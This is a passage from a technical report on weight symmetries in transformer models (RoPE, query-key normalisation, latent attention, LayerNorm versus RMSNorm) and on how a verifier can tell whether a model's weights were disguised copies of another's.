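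An obfuscator could also insert a full matrix after RoPE. This would add a computation that the original architecture does not have, so it would not be an exact weight symmetry, and a verifier who can see the code would notice the change.

### Why a key bias matters under RoPE

Morrow showed that a key bias $b_K$ has no effect in plain attention because it only shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount.

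With RoPE, the model rotates the bias along with the rest of the key. The rotated key of token $j$ is $R(j)(W_K x_j + b_K)$, and the bias contributes

$$q_i^\top R(j - i)\, b_K$$

to the score. This depends on $j$, so it is no longer a common shift. Take the pair that turns by 90 degrees per position, with $q = (1, 0)$ and $b_K = (0, 1)$. The bias adds 0 to the token's score for itself, 1 to the token just before it, 0 to the next one back and −1 to the one before that. After exponentiation, the preceding token counts about 2.7 times as much relative to the current token as it would without the bias. The head can thus favour a certain distance whatever the tokens there contain, which a key bias in plain attention can't do.

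Softmax removes the key bias for every query only if $R(n)\, b_K$ is the same at all distances $n$. With no zero frequencies, this requires $b_K = 0$. The obfuscator can therefore no longer replace the key bias, only transform it along with $W_K$. In a model such as Qwen2.5, which has RoPE and biases on both queries and keys, a verifier can also compare the key bias, up to one complex number per pair.

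### Two ways to arrange the pairs

Which coordinates form a pair is a convention, and two are in common use. Tran and colleagues and van Breugel and colleagues pair neighbours: coordinates 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on. Meta's original code for Llama does the same. The version of Llama in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run open-weight models, splits the head into halves and pairs each coordinate in the first half with its counterpart in the second. For a head of dimension 8, the pairs are:

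| Frequency | Adjacent pairs | Split halves |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$ | 1 and 2 | 1 and 5 |
| $\varphi_2$ | 3 and 4 | 2 and 6 |
| $\varphi_3$ | 5 and 6 | 3 and 7 |
| $\varphi_4$ | 7 and 8 | 4 and 8 |

With head dimension 128, the split-halves layout pairs coordinate 1 with 65, 2 with 66, and so on up to 64 with 128. The mathematics is the same in both layouts. If $\Pi$ is the permutation that takes one order to the other, the rotations $R(n)$ become $\Pi R(n) \Pi^\top$, and replacing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Pi W_Q$ and $\Pi W_K$ gives the same scores. In the adjacent layout, the permitted matrices $A$ have two-by-two blocks along the diagonal. In the split layout, they have the form

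$$\begin{pmatrix} D_a & -D_b \\ D_b & D_a \end{pmatrix},$$

where $D_a$ and $D_b$ are diagonal 64-by-64 matrices that contain the values of $a$ and $b$ for each pair.

This reordering works only if the code changes along with the weights, so it is not a symmetry of either version. Loading weights from one layout into code written for the other gives a model that rotates the wrong coordinates together. A verifier also has to establish the layout of both models before comparing them, because two files of the same Llama model, one in each layout, have the same query and key rows in a different order. A pair-by-pair comparison would wrongly report a mismatch.

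## What widens or narrows the rotary limit?

The limit of one complex number per rotary pair holds when every pair rotates at a different speed and the rotation acts directly on $W_Q x$ and $W_K x$. Many current models leave some coordinates unrotated, which gives a head's queries and keys much more freedom. Many also normalise queries and keys before the rotation, which restricts them much more than the one-number limit does.

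### Pairs that share a frequency

Take a head with two rotary pairs and write each pair as a complex number: $q_1, q_2$ for the query and $k_1, k_2$ for the key. At distance $n$, their contribution to the score is the real part of

$$\bar q_1 k_1 e^{\mathrm{i} n\varphi_1} + \bar q_2 k_2 e^{\mathrm{i} n\varphi_2},$$

where $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. Suppose an obfuscator mixes the pairs by adding $q_2$ to $q_1$ and subtracting $k_1$ from $k_2$. In plain attention the two changes cancel. Here they add

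$$\bar q_2 k_1 \left(e^{\mathrm{i} n\varphi_1} - e^{\mathrm{i} n\varphi_2}\right),$$

which is zero at every distance only if the two frequencies are equal.

When $m$ pairs share a frequency, the rotation multiplies all $m$ complex numbers by the same factor, which commutes with every complex $m$-by-$m$ matrix. The obfuscator can therefore multiply the query pairs by any invertible complex matrix $M$ and the key pairs by the inverse of its conjugate transpose. No other real matrix works, because it would have to commute with a quarter turn of all $m$ pairs, and only the complex matrices do. The group for these pairs is $GL(m, \mathbb{C})$, as Yao and colleagues also find. It has $2m^2$ dimensions, compared with $2m$ when the pairs all have different frequencies. If all 64 pairs of a head shared one frequency, the head's group would have 8,192 dimensions, half as many as in plain attention.

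The standard formula gives every pair a different frequency, because it makes each pair slower than the one before by a fixed factor. *LeRoPE* (2026) learns the frequencies in training. Two learned frequencies are unlikely to be exactly equal, but treating them as weights creates a different symmetry, in which the obfuscator can swap two pairs if their frequencies move with them. Something similar could happen in models compressed with *RACE* (Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2026), which deletes whole rotary pairs and keeps the original frequency of each remaining pair. If the model's files store these frequencies as a list, the order of the list is arbitrary. A verifier can undo the reordering by sorting the pairs by frequency.

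### Coordinates that do not rotate

A frequency of zero gives more freedom than a repeated nonzero frequency. The derivation of the rotary limit used the sum $R(1) + R(-1)$, whose diagonal entries $2\cos\varphi_p$ equal 2 for unrotated coordinates and are smaller for rotated ones, so the two kinds still cannot mix. But the rotation acts as the identity on the unrotated coordinates, so it does not restrict how they mix with each other. If there are $u$ of them, any matrix in $GL(u)$ is allowed, however they are divided into pairs.

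Partial rotary embeddings use this arrangement: the model rotates $r$ of a head's $d$ coordinates and leaves the others alone. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) describes the unrotated part in the same way, as subspaces with frequency zero. The freedom of a key head is then

$$r + (d - r)^2$$

dimensions. If the example model rotated only a quarter of each head, it would have $32 + 96^2 = 9{,}248$ dimensions per key head instead of 128.

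Suppose one rotating pair contributes 0 to the score at distance 0 and 1 at distance −1, and two unrotated coordinates have query $(1, 2)$ and key $(3, 1)$. The matrix $A$ from the plain attention example leaves the unrotated contribution at $1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 5$, so the scores remain 5 and 6.

Tenison and colleagues found the same boundary by asking which query and key coordinates one can delete without disturbing the rotation of the others. They prove that one must delete both coordinates in a pair or neither, provided that every pair actually rotates at some position. They note that unrotated coordinates need not follow this rule.

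The rotated coordinates of a key bias matter, as in standard RoPE, but the unrotated ones have no effect, as in plain attention. The obfuscator can therefore replace the unrotated coordinates with any values.

In a layer with no position encoding, $r$ is zero and the symmetry group is again the full $GL(d)$. Van Breugel and colleagues note this for their own method, which could then use any invertible matrix for each head. If a model combines such layers with rotary ones, a verifier has to work out the symmetries of each layer separately.

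### Very slow pairs

A pair that turns very slowly is almost unrotated. With Llama 3's base of 500,000 and a head dimension of 128, the slowest pair turns by about 0.02 radians, or 1.2 degrees, over 8,192 tokens. Eight of the 64 pairs turn by less than 0.1 radians over that distance. If these eight did not turn at all, their 16 coordinates would have $16^2 = 256$ degrees of freedom instead of 16.

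Suppose the obfuscator reflects the slowest pair, which is not an exact symmetry of standard RoPE. With $q = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0, 1)$, the pair contributes 0.02 to the score at a distance of 8,192 tokens, and −0.02 after the reflection. At 100 tokens, the two contributions differ by only about 0.0005, which is less than the rounding error for numbers near one in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for running models. Mixing two slow pairs, as above, causes an error of at most $|n|\,|\varphi_1 - \varphi_2|$ times the size of the entries involved.

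Limiting the context does not make these changes exact symmetries. In exact arithmetic, distances of one and two tokens are enough to force $A$ to commute with the rotations, however slow they are. The error is small at short distances but grows with distance, and it is larger in heads with large query and key entries. A verifier who tests a suspected copy only on short prompts could mistake a near-symmetry for an exact one.

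The number of slow pairs in a partial rotary embedding depends on how it assigns frequencies. In a copy of Qwen3.5-9B's configuration on Hugging Face, the base is 10 million, the context is 262,144 tokens, and a quarter of each head is rotated. The usual formula spreads the frequencies over only the rotated coordinates, which form 32 pairs here. The slowest pair turns by about 2.5 degrees over the entire context.

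Google's Gemma 4 avoids such slow pairs in its global attention layers, where a token can attend to the whole context. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) explains that Gemma 4 calculates frequencies for the full head and uses only the fastest quarter of them. With 512-coordinate heads and a base of 1 million, the slowest of the 64 rotating pairs completes a turn about every 188 tokens.

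The two designs also rotate different coordinates. The documentation for *gemma4 rope* in vLLM, a library for running language models, describes a split-halves layout over the full head, with zero frequencies for the unrotated pairs, so coordinates 1 to 64 pair with 257 to 320. In the usual partial layout, the rotated coordinates are all at the start of the head.

### Multi-head latent attention

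Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, separates rotated and unrotated coordinates completely. For each token $j$, the model stores a content vector $c_j$, from which every head computes its own keys and values. It also stores one rotary key $k_j$ that all heads share. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *QuantMLA*, list DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K3, LongCat-2.0 and GLM-5.3 among the models with this design. If head $h$ has a content query $u_i$ and a rotary query $q_i$, its score is

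$$u_i^\top W_K^{(h)} c_j + q_i^\top R(j - i)\, k_j,$$

up to a constant factor.

The first term has no rotation, and each head has its own $W_K^{(h)}$, so the obfuscator can insert any invertible matrix between $u_i$ and $W_K^{(h)}$, separately for each head. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads with 128 content coordinates each, which gives $128 \times 128^2$, or about 2.1 million, dimensions per layer. In the second term, the obfuscator can choose only one complex number per rotary pair, and all heads must use the same numbers because they share the rotary key. With 32 rotary pairs, that gives 64 dimensions for the whole layer.

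The content vector adds another freedom. The model computes $z = W_c x$ and applies RMSNorm with a diagonal matrix of gains $\Gamma$. Every matrix $W$ that takes $c$ as input follows immediately. Su and colleagues choose an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and a diagonal matrix $S$ with positive entries, and make these replacements:

$$W_c \to Q W_c, \qquad \Gamma \to S, \qquad W \to W \Gamma Q^\top S^{-1}.$$

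$Q$ does not change the length of $z$, so the normalised vector $\hat z$ becomes $Q \hat z$. The next matrix then gives

$$W \Gamma Q^\top S^{-1} S Q \hat z = W \Gamma \hat z,$$

as before. For a content vector with 512 coordinates, as in DeepSeek-V3, $Q$ has 130,816 dimensions and $S$ has 512.

The method trains these matrices and the rotary scales and angles so that the model can store its content vectors and rotary keys in four bits. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, plain rounding lowers the average score over ten tasks from 66.80 to 61.02, while the transformed model scores 66.54.

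### Normalising queries and keys

Many recent models apply RMSNorm to each head's query and key before RoPE, mainly to make training more stable. If $G_Q$ is the diagonal matrix of query gains, the head rotates

$$\frac{G_Q\, q}{\mathrm{rms}(q)}, \qquad q = W_Q x,$$

instead of $q$, and it treats the key in the same way with its own gains $G_K$. A change to $W_Q$ must now pass through a division and a multiplication by gains before it reaches the rotation.

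Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues (2026), in *WUSH-KV*, worked out what can pass while the gains stay fixed. They wanted to make keys easier to store in few bits by multiplying a transform $T$ into the weights. To pass through RoPE, $T$ must be a scaled rotation in each pair. To pass through the normalisation, it must satisfy

$$T\, \frac{G q}{\mathrm{rms}(q)} = \frac{G T q}{\mathrm{rms}(Tq)}$$

for every nonzero $q$. Chen and colleagues conclude that $T$ is orthogonal and commutes with $G$. To see why, note that $TGq$ and $GTq$ point in the same direction for every $q$, which is possible only if $TG = c\,GT$ for some positive number $c$. Taking determinants gives $c = 1$, so $T$ commutes with $G$. The two denominators must then be equal for every $q$, so $T$ preserves length.

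In a pair with gains $g_1$ and $g_2$, let $T$ have the block with rows $(a, -b)$ and $(b, a)$. Multiplying it by the gains in both orders gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} a g_1 & -b g_2 \\ b g_1 & a g_2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} a g_1 & -b g_1 \\ b g_2 & a g_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These are equal only if $b(g_1 - g_2) = 0$. Generic gains differ, so $b = 0$, and preserving length requires $a = \pm 1$. The only remaining symmetry is to flip the sign of both coordinates in a pair. A head with 64 pairs has $2^{64}$ choices of which pairs to flip, but no continuous freedom. Query heads that share a key head must flip the same pairs.

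Sign flips do not help with rounding because they leave the size of every entry unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore apply their key transform after RoPE, which takes extra computation. Sign flips are more useful to an obfuscator, because flipping half the pairs brings the cosine similarity between the old and new $W_Q$ to zero if the pairs' rows have similar lengths. But a verifier who compares the matrices row by row and ignores signs will find every row unchanged.

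Without gains, each pair can be rotated again. Van Breugel and colleagues say that their scaled rotations remain valid through an RMSNorm exactly when it has no gains. This is true of the rotations, but not if the pairs are scaled unequally. For example, suppose the query and key are both $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which is two pairs each. After normalisation without gains, their product at distance zero is 4. If the obfuscator multiplies the first key pair by 3 and divides the first query pair by 3, the key becomes $(3, 0, 1, 0)$ and the query becomes $(1/3, 0, 1, 0)$ before normalisation. Normalisation then changes their lengths by different factors, and the product falls to 2.4.

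*Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) uses RoPE with this kind of gain-free normalisation. In the example model, this design would allow one angle for each of the 64 pairs in each of the 8 key heads, or 512 dimensions per layer.

With or without gains, the obfuscator can also multiply all of a head's query weights by a positive number, because the normalisation divides it out. The same works for each key head. Chen and colleagues' condition does not cover this change because it requires the same matrix before and after the normalisation. RMSNorm adds a tiny constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is exact only if that constant is zero. Qwen3.5-9B sets it to one millionth, so the error is very small for queries of ordinary size.

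### What returns if the gains can change too

Chen and colleagues mention that more transforms may be possible if the gains can change, but they do not pursue this. The derivation below is original to this report. It considers one head at a time and assumes that a layer's query heads share one set of gains and its key heads share another, as in Qwen3.

Let the obfuscator replace $W_Q$ by $P W_Q$ and the gains $G$ by $G'$. The result before RoPE must be the old one multiplied by a matrix $T$ that commutes with the rotations:

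$$\frac{G' P q}{\mathrm{rms}(Pq)} = T\, \frac{G q}{\mathrm{rms}(q)}.$$

By the same argument about directions and lengths, $P$ must be a positive number times the orthogonal matrix $O = G'^{-1} T G$. In one pair, let $T$ rotate by an angle $\alpha$ and scale by $\rho$. The two columns of $O$ are perpendicular only if

$$\sin\alpha \cos\alpha \left( \frac{1}{g_2'^2} - \frac{1}{g_1'^2} \right) = 0.$$

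If the new gains had the same size, both columns could have length one only if the old gains also had the same size, which generic gains do not. So $\alpha$ is a multiple of 90 degrees. This gives the obfuscator two options besides the sign flips:

- Turn a pair by 90 degrees in all query and key heads of the layer, and exchange the pair's two gains in both $G_Q$ and $G_K$. The turn has to happen in every head because the heads share the gains.
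- Multiply both query gains of a pair by $\rho$ and divide both key gains by $\rho$, without changing $W_Q$ or $W_K$.

The obfuscator can also flip the sign of a gain and of the matching row in every head that uses it, which leaves even the normalised vector unchanged. A verifier can undo this by making all gains positive.

We can check these changes by substitution in a head with a single coordinate pair that turns by 90 degrees per position. Let $q = (7, 1)$ with gains $(5, 10)$ and $k = (1, 1)$ with gains $(1, 3)$. The root mean squares are 5 and 1, so the vectors that enter RoPE are $(7, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$.

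| Change | Query before RoPE | Key before RoPE | n = 0 | n = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 2) | (1, 3) | 13 | 19 |
| Quarter turn, old gains | (−1, 14) | (−1, 3) | 43 | 11 |
| Quarter turn, gains exchanged | (−2, 7) | (−3, 1) | 13 | 19 |
| Query gains doubled, key gains halved | (14, 4) | (1/2, 3/2) | 13 | 19 |
| Query weights tripled | (7, 2) | (1, 3) | 13 | 19 |

If the example model normalised its queries and keys with gains, each layer would have 64 scales that could be moved between the query and key gains, plus one scale for each of its 32 query heads and 8 key heads. That makes 104 continuous dimensions, compared with 1,024 without the normalisation. Tran and colleagues' theorem does not cover normalised queries and keys, so this count could miss symmetries that change several heads together.

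Normalisation also removes most of the symmetry that partial rotary embeddings restore. An unrotated coordinate contributes to the attention score the product of its normalised query and key entries, times the product of its two gains. A matrix that mixes these coordinates must be orthogonal on both the query and key sides to pass through the normalisation, and must keep the matrix of gain products diagonal. If the original gain products all differ in magnitude, only reorderings and sign changes meet both conditions. The obfuscator can therefore reorder the unrotated coordinates in all heads at once and move one scale per coordinate between the query and key gains.

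### Which designs current models use

According to Qwen's model card, the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5-27B have 24 query heads and 4 key-value heads, each with 256 coordinates, of which 64 are rotated. Code documentation from UbiquitousLearning shows that these layers also normalise queries and keys. Without this normalisation, the rotary limit would leave $4 \times (64 + 192^2) = 147{,}712$ dimensions per layer. With it, there are 32 scales for rotary pairs, 192 for unrotated coordinates and 28 for heads, or 252 in total. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention whose symmetries need a separate derivation.

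The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has 10 global layers and 50 local layers, in which each token attends only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the model keeps query-key normalisation from Gemma 3 and uses partial rotation in the global layers.

| Model | Rotated coordinates | Query-key normalisation | Freedom in queries and keys |
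|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | all 128 | no | one complex number per pair in each key head |
| Qwen3 | all 128 | yes | sign flips, shared quarter turns, one scale per pair and per head |
| Qwen3.5, full attention | 64 of 256 | yes | as in Qwen3, plus reordering and one scale for each unrotated coordinate |
| Gemma 4, local layers | all 256 | yes | as in Qwen3 |
| Gemma 4, global layers | 128 of 512 | yes | as in Qwen3.5 |
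| DeepSeek-V3 | separate rotary key of 64 | only on the vectors from which heads compute content queries, keys and values | any invertible matrix per head for content, one complex number per rotary pair for the layer |

Gemma 4 also restricts values and outputs, which RoPE does not restrict. MaxText, a library for training language models, has code for Gemma 4 that normalises values as well as queries and keys. The obfuscator can therefore multiply a head's $W_V$ only by an orthogonal matrix and a scale, not by any invertible matrix. The global layers are more restricted. In the 26-billion-parameter version, according to code quoted on Hugging Face, these layers compute keys and values from the same weights. Any change to the values also changes the keys, so it has to be one of the few that query-key normalisation and RoPE allow.

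## Why does LayerNorm block rotations that RMSNorm allows?

The symmetries so far act inside one attention layer, where a change to one matrix cancels in the next. An obfuscator can also change the coordinates of the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and adds to it, so this changes every matrix in the model, and the change must commute with the normalisation at the start of each block. RMSNorm commutes with every rotation once its gains are folded into the next weight matrices, but LayerNorm commutes only with rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed.

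### One rotation for the whole model

For a vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates, RMSNorm without gains computes $x/\mathrm{rms}(x)$. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ does not change the length of $x$, so, as with the content vector in multi-head latent attention,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

The identity stays exact even with the small constant that implementations add to the mean square, because $Q$ leaves the mean square unchanged, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out.

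Write $E$ for the embedding matrix, whose columns are the token vectors, and $U$ for the output layer, which turns the last normalised vector into one score per token. The obfuscator picks a single $Q$ and makes these replacements throughout the model:

$$E \to QE, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to Q W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}} Q^\top, \qquad U \to U Q^\top.$$

If a writing matrix has a bias, the obfuscator multiplies that by $Q$ too.

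The stream now starts as $Qx$ instead of $x$. Normalising it gives $Q\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the old normalised vector, and each reading matrix undoes the rotation: $W Q^\top Q \hat x = W \hat x$. The heads and neurons therefore receive the same inputs as before, with or without RoPE and whatever the activation function. Their outputs are multiplied by $Q$ before being added to the stream, so the next block also receives $Q$ times the old stream. At the end, the logits are unchanged because $U Q^\top Q \hat x = U \hat x$. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states this as Theorem 1 and calls the property computational invariance.

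An invertible matrix that stretches some directions more than others does not give a symmetry. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(7, 1)$ multiplies the root mean square of $(1, 1)$ by 5 and that of $(1, 0)$ by 7. RMSNorm then divides the first vector by an extra factor of 5 and the second by an extra factor of 7, and no fixed reading matrix can undo both.

Most models have gains, which stand between the normalised vector and $Q^\top$. The reading matrices come right after the gains, so the obfuscator can fold the gains into them and set every gain to one. This works because $W(\Gamma \hat x) = (W\Gamma)\hat x$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. Some models don't allow this folding. In query-key normalisation, RoPE comes right after the gains, so no matrix can absorb them. If no gain is zero, the obfuscator can also leave the gains as they are and replace $W$ with $W \Gamma Q^\top \Gamma^{-1}$.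 Carlini and colleagues do this in their proof, and QuantMLA does much the same after the content vector's RMSNorm.

### LayerNorm is centring followed by RMSNorm

Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of $n$ ones. The matrix

$$C = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top$$

subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each of them. The standard deviation of $x$ is the root mean square of $Cx$, so apart from gains and offsets,

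$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Cx).$$

The RMSNorm part commutes with every rotation, so any obstacle must come from $C$.

Rotating a vector before LayerNorm can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. Suppose $x = (3, 1)$ and the rotation is the quarter turn that sends $(u, v)$ to $(-v, u)$. The mean of $x$ is 2, so centring gives $(1, -1)$, which already has root mean square 1. Rotating this gives $(1, 1)$. If the rotation comes first, it gives $(-1, 3)$, which has mean 1. Centring then gives $(-2, 2)$, and dividing by its root mean square, 2, gives $(-1, 1)$.

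| | Normalise, then turn | Turn, then normalise |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (−0.45, 1.34) | (−0.45, 1.34) |
| LayerNorm | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

To see what went wrong, split $x$ into a part along the all-ones vector and a part with mean zero:

$$(3, 1) = 2\,(1, 1) + (1, -1).$$

LayerNorm removes the $(1, 1)$ part of the vector $2\,(1, 1) + (1, -1)$, so the model only uses the $(1, -1)$ part. The quarter turn sends $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, so the turned vector is $2\,(-1, 1) + (1, 1)$. LayerNorm still removes the part along $(1, 1)$, but after the turn this is the part the model uses, and the part that LayerNorm used to remove is kept. No reading matrix can repair this, because LayerNorm removes the information before the matrix is applied.

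### What LayerNorm still allows

A rotation $Q$ commutes with LayerNorm exactly when it maps the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$ to $\mathbf 1$ or $-\mathbf 1$, which keeps the mean separate from the rest of the vector. LayerNorm maps $\mathbf 1$ to zero, and rotating zero gives zero, so LayerNorm must also map $Q\mathbf 1$ to zero. All coordinates of $Q\mathbf 1$ must therefore be equal, and since $Q$ preserves length, $Q\mathbf 1 = \pm\mathbf 1$. Conversely, any such $Q$ satisfies $Q \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top Q^\top = \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top$, so it commutes with the centering matrix $C$ and with LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues impose the same condition in their proof for LayerNorm models.

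With two coordinates, that leaves only the identity, swapping the two coordinates, and the negatives of these. With more coordinates, many rotations that mix all of them are allowed. One example, which works for any $n$, replaces each coordinate with twice the vector's mean minus that coordinate. It turns $(3, 0, 0)$, whose mean is 1, into $(-1, 2, 2)$. Both vectors have mean 1, and their centred versions are $(2, -1, -1)$ and $(-2, 1, 1)$, so rotating before or after LayerNorm gives the same result.

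A random rotation will almost certainly break a LayerNorm model, but the obfuscator can instead pick a random rotation of the mean-zero vectors that leaves $\mathbf 1$ unchanged. At width 4,096, this restriction removes only 4,095 of the rotation group's roughly 8.4 million dimensions, and the rotated weights look just as unfamiliar.

LayerNorm also gives the obfuscator a freedom that RMSNorm doesn't. Because $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + k\mathbf 1) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)$ for every number $k$, it makes no difference how much of the all-ones vector the stream contains. For example, $(3, 1)$ and $(13, 11)$ both become $(1, -1)$, while RMSNorm turns them into $(1.34, 0.45)$ and $(1.08, 0.91)$. The obfuscator can therefore add any number to a column of a writing matrix, as long as it is the same number for every entry in the column, and can do the same to any token's embedding or to the bias of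 a writing matrix. In formulas,

$$W_{\text{write}} \to W_{\text{write}} + \mathbf 1 a^\top, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}} + r \mathbf 1^\top,$$

with a new choice of $a$ or $r$ for every matrix. The second change works because the coordinates of the normalised vector add up to zero, so a constant added to a whole row of a reading matrix contributes nothing. (This assumes that the gains are already folded in.)

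If the example model had LayerNorm, each layer would have one free number for each of its 18,432 writing columns and each of its 34,816 reading rows. These 53,248 dimensions per layer far exceed the 4,095 dimensions of rotation that the whole model would lose. An obfuscator could also use them to defeat a naive comparison of weights. If a row averages about zero, adding a constant row ten times as long lowers the cosine similarity between the old and new rows to about 0.1, although the large constant reduces precision somewhat when the weights are stored in few bits.

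A verifier can remove this disguise completely by subtracting the mean from every row of the reading matrices and every column of the writing matrices. Interpretability researchers already do this for other reasons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) folds in the gains and centres both kinds of matrix so that cosine similarities between weights are meaningful, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) derives the same steps for comparing attention heads. The verifier has to centre the matrices before measuring anything else. For example, the obfuscator can set the column sums of the writing matrices to anything, so they can't serve as a fingerprint even though the surviving rotations preserve them up to a common sign.

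### If the gains stay in place

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives a much smaller group. LayerNorm allows only reorderings of the stream's coordinates and one sign flip of all coordinates together, while RMSNorm allows reorderings and a separate sign flip for each coordinate. The group is smaller because Sweeney requires the same $Q$ to act on the vector before normalisation and on the vector after the gains, so $Q$ has to keep $\Gamma$ diagonal in every layer. Only reorderings and sign flips do that, unless two coordinates have equal gains throughout the model. No two coordinates did in five public checkpoints that Sweeney examined.

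This definition suits someone who wants to transfer a list of important coordinates from one model to another. An obfuscator can do more than the definition covers, because folding gains is just another change to the weights, and Sweeney notes that folding restores the full $O(n)$ symmetry.

The separate sign flips are a good test of the difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm, because flipping the sign of one coordinate changes a vector's mean but not its root mean square. Sweeney applied allowed changes to seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the outputs moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Random sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved its outputs by 105.8.

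Sign flips also matter for matching. Sweeney scrambled RMSNorm models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a known reordering and known signs, then tried to recover the reordering from the models' activations. Matching coordinates by positive correlation, as is common for LayerNorm models, recovered only about half of the reordering. Ignoring the sign of the correlation recovered all of it, because a flipped coordinate correlates negatively with its true partner.

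### Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm

For vectors with mean zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm do the same thing. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, used this to turn one kind of model into the other and make it faster. Ashkboos and colleagues use the same conversion in SliceGPT to make the full set of rotations available. LayerNorm usually adds a learned offset $\beta$ after multiplying by the gains, so a reading matrix $W$ with bias $b$ computes $W(\Gamma \hat x + \beta) + b$. The conversion then has these steps:

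1. Centre every token embedding, $E \to CE$, and every learned position vector if the model has them.
2. Centre every writing matrix and its bias, $W \to CW$ and $b \to Cb$.
3. Fold gains and offsets into the reading matrices that follow, $b \to b + W\beta$ and then $W \to W\Gamma$. Do the same for the output layer.
4. Replace every LayerNorm by RMSNorm without gains.

The obfuscator can then rotate the result by any orthogonal $Q$.

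To prove that the outputs stay the same, let $x$ be the stream of the original model at some point and $\tilde x$ the stream of the converted one. The claim is that $\tilde x = Cx$ everywhere. It holds at the start because of step 1. Suppose it holds before some block. The block normalises $\tilde x$ and gets

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\tilde x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Cx) = \hat x,$$

the same vector that LayerNorm produced before gains and offset. A reading matrix then computes

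$$W\Gamma \hat x + W\beta + b = W(\Gamma \hat x + \beta) + b,$$

as in the original. So the heads or neurons produce the same vector $z$, and the block writes $C(Wz + b)$ instead of $Wz + b$. The new stream is $Cx + C(Wz + b) = C(x + Wz + b)$, so the claim also holds after the block. At the end, the output layer receives the same normalised vector and gives the same scores. The small constant in the denominator causes no error, because the variance of $x$ equals the mean square of $Cx$.

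Steps 1 and 2 use only the additive freedom that the LayerNorm model already had, choosing amounts that make every mean zero. Step 3 is ordinary folding. Only step 4 goes beyond an exact weight symmetry, because it changes the architecture. The converted model's configuration lists RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. A verifier who rejects pairs with different layer types would reject the original and converted models without comparing their weights, so the safe procedure is to convert both models before checking them.

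One innocent reason to convert a model from LayerNorm to RMSNorm is speed. Jiang and colleagues report savings of 1 to 10 per cent in training and inference time. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversion speeds up inference by 2 to 12 per cent. It also gives a general test for whether a LayerNorm in an arbitrary network can become an RMSNorm. The test is an algorithm that works backwards from the LayerNorm through everything that feeds into it. Linear layers pass because their weights can be centred, and a sum passes if each of its terms does. A nonlinear operation directly in the path fails unless one adds an explicit centring step after it.

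Jiang and colleagues also reduce the width of the converted model. A vector with mean zero has one redundant coordinate, because the last is minus the sum of the others, so they drop it and get an equivalent model of width $n - 1$. A rotation can also remove one coordinate. If $Q$ sends the all-ones direction to the last coordinate, that coordinate of the stream is always zero, and the obfuscator can delete it from every matrix after adjusting the reading matrices and the small constant for the new width. GPT-2 Small, with width 768, would become an RMSNorm model of width 767. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing $Q$ with a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns can make a model wider without changing its function. Two models may therefore have a common origin even if their widths differ.

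### The direction that no layer writes to

Conversion leaves a trace in the weights. Every centred writing matrix satisfies $\mathbf 1^\top C W = 0$, so it never writes along the all-ones direction. A rotation moves this direction to $Q\mathbf 1$, and

$$(Q\mathbf 1)^\top (QCW) = \mathbf 1^\top Q^\top Q C W = \mathbf 1^\top C W = 0.$$

All the writing matrices, their biases and the embeddings therefore still share one direction they never write to. For a small example, take the writing matrix

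$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Centring the matrix's columns gives $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. A quarter turn takes these to $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. It also takes $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to both rotated columns.

A verifier can detect the direction without knowing $Q$ by summing $WW^\top$ over all writing matrices and the embedding, then computing the eigenvalues of the resulting $n$-by-$n$ matrix. In a converted model, the smallest eigenvalue is zero. In a model trained with RMSNorm from the start, nothing forces the writing matrices to avoid a common direction, and for generic weights the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

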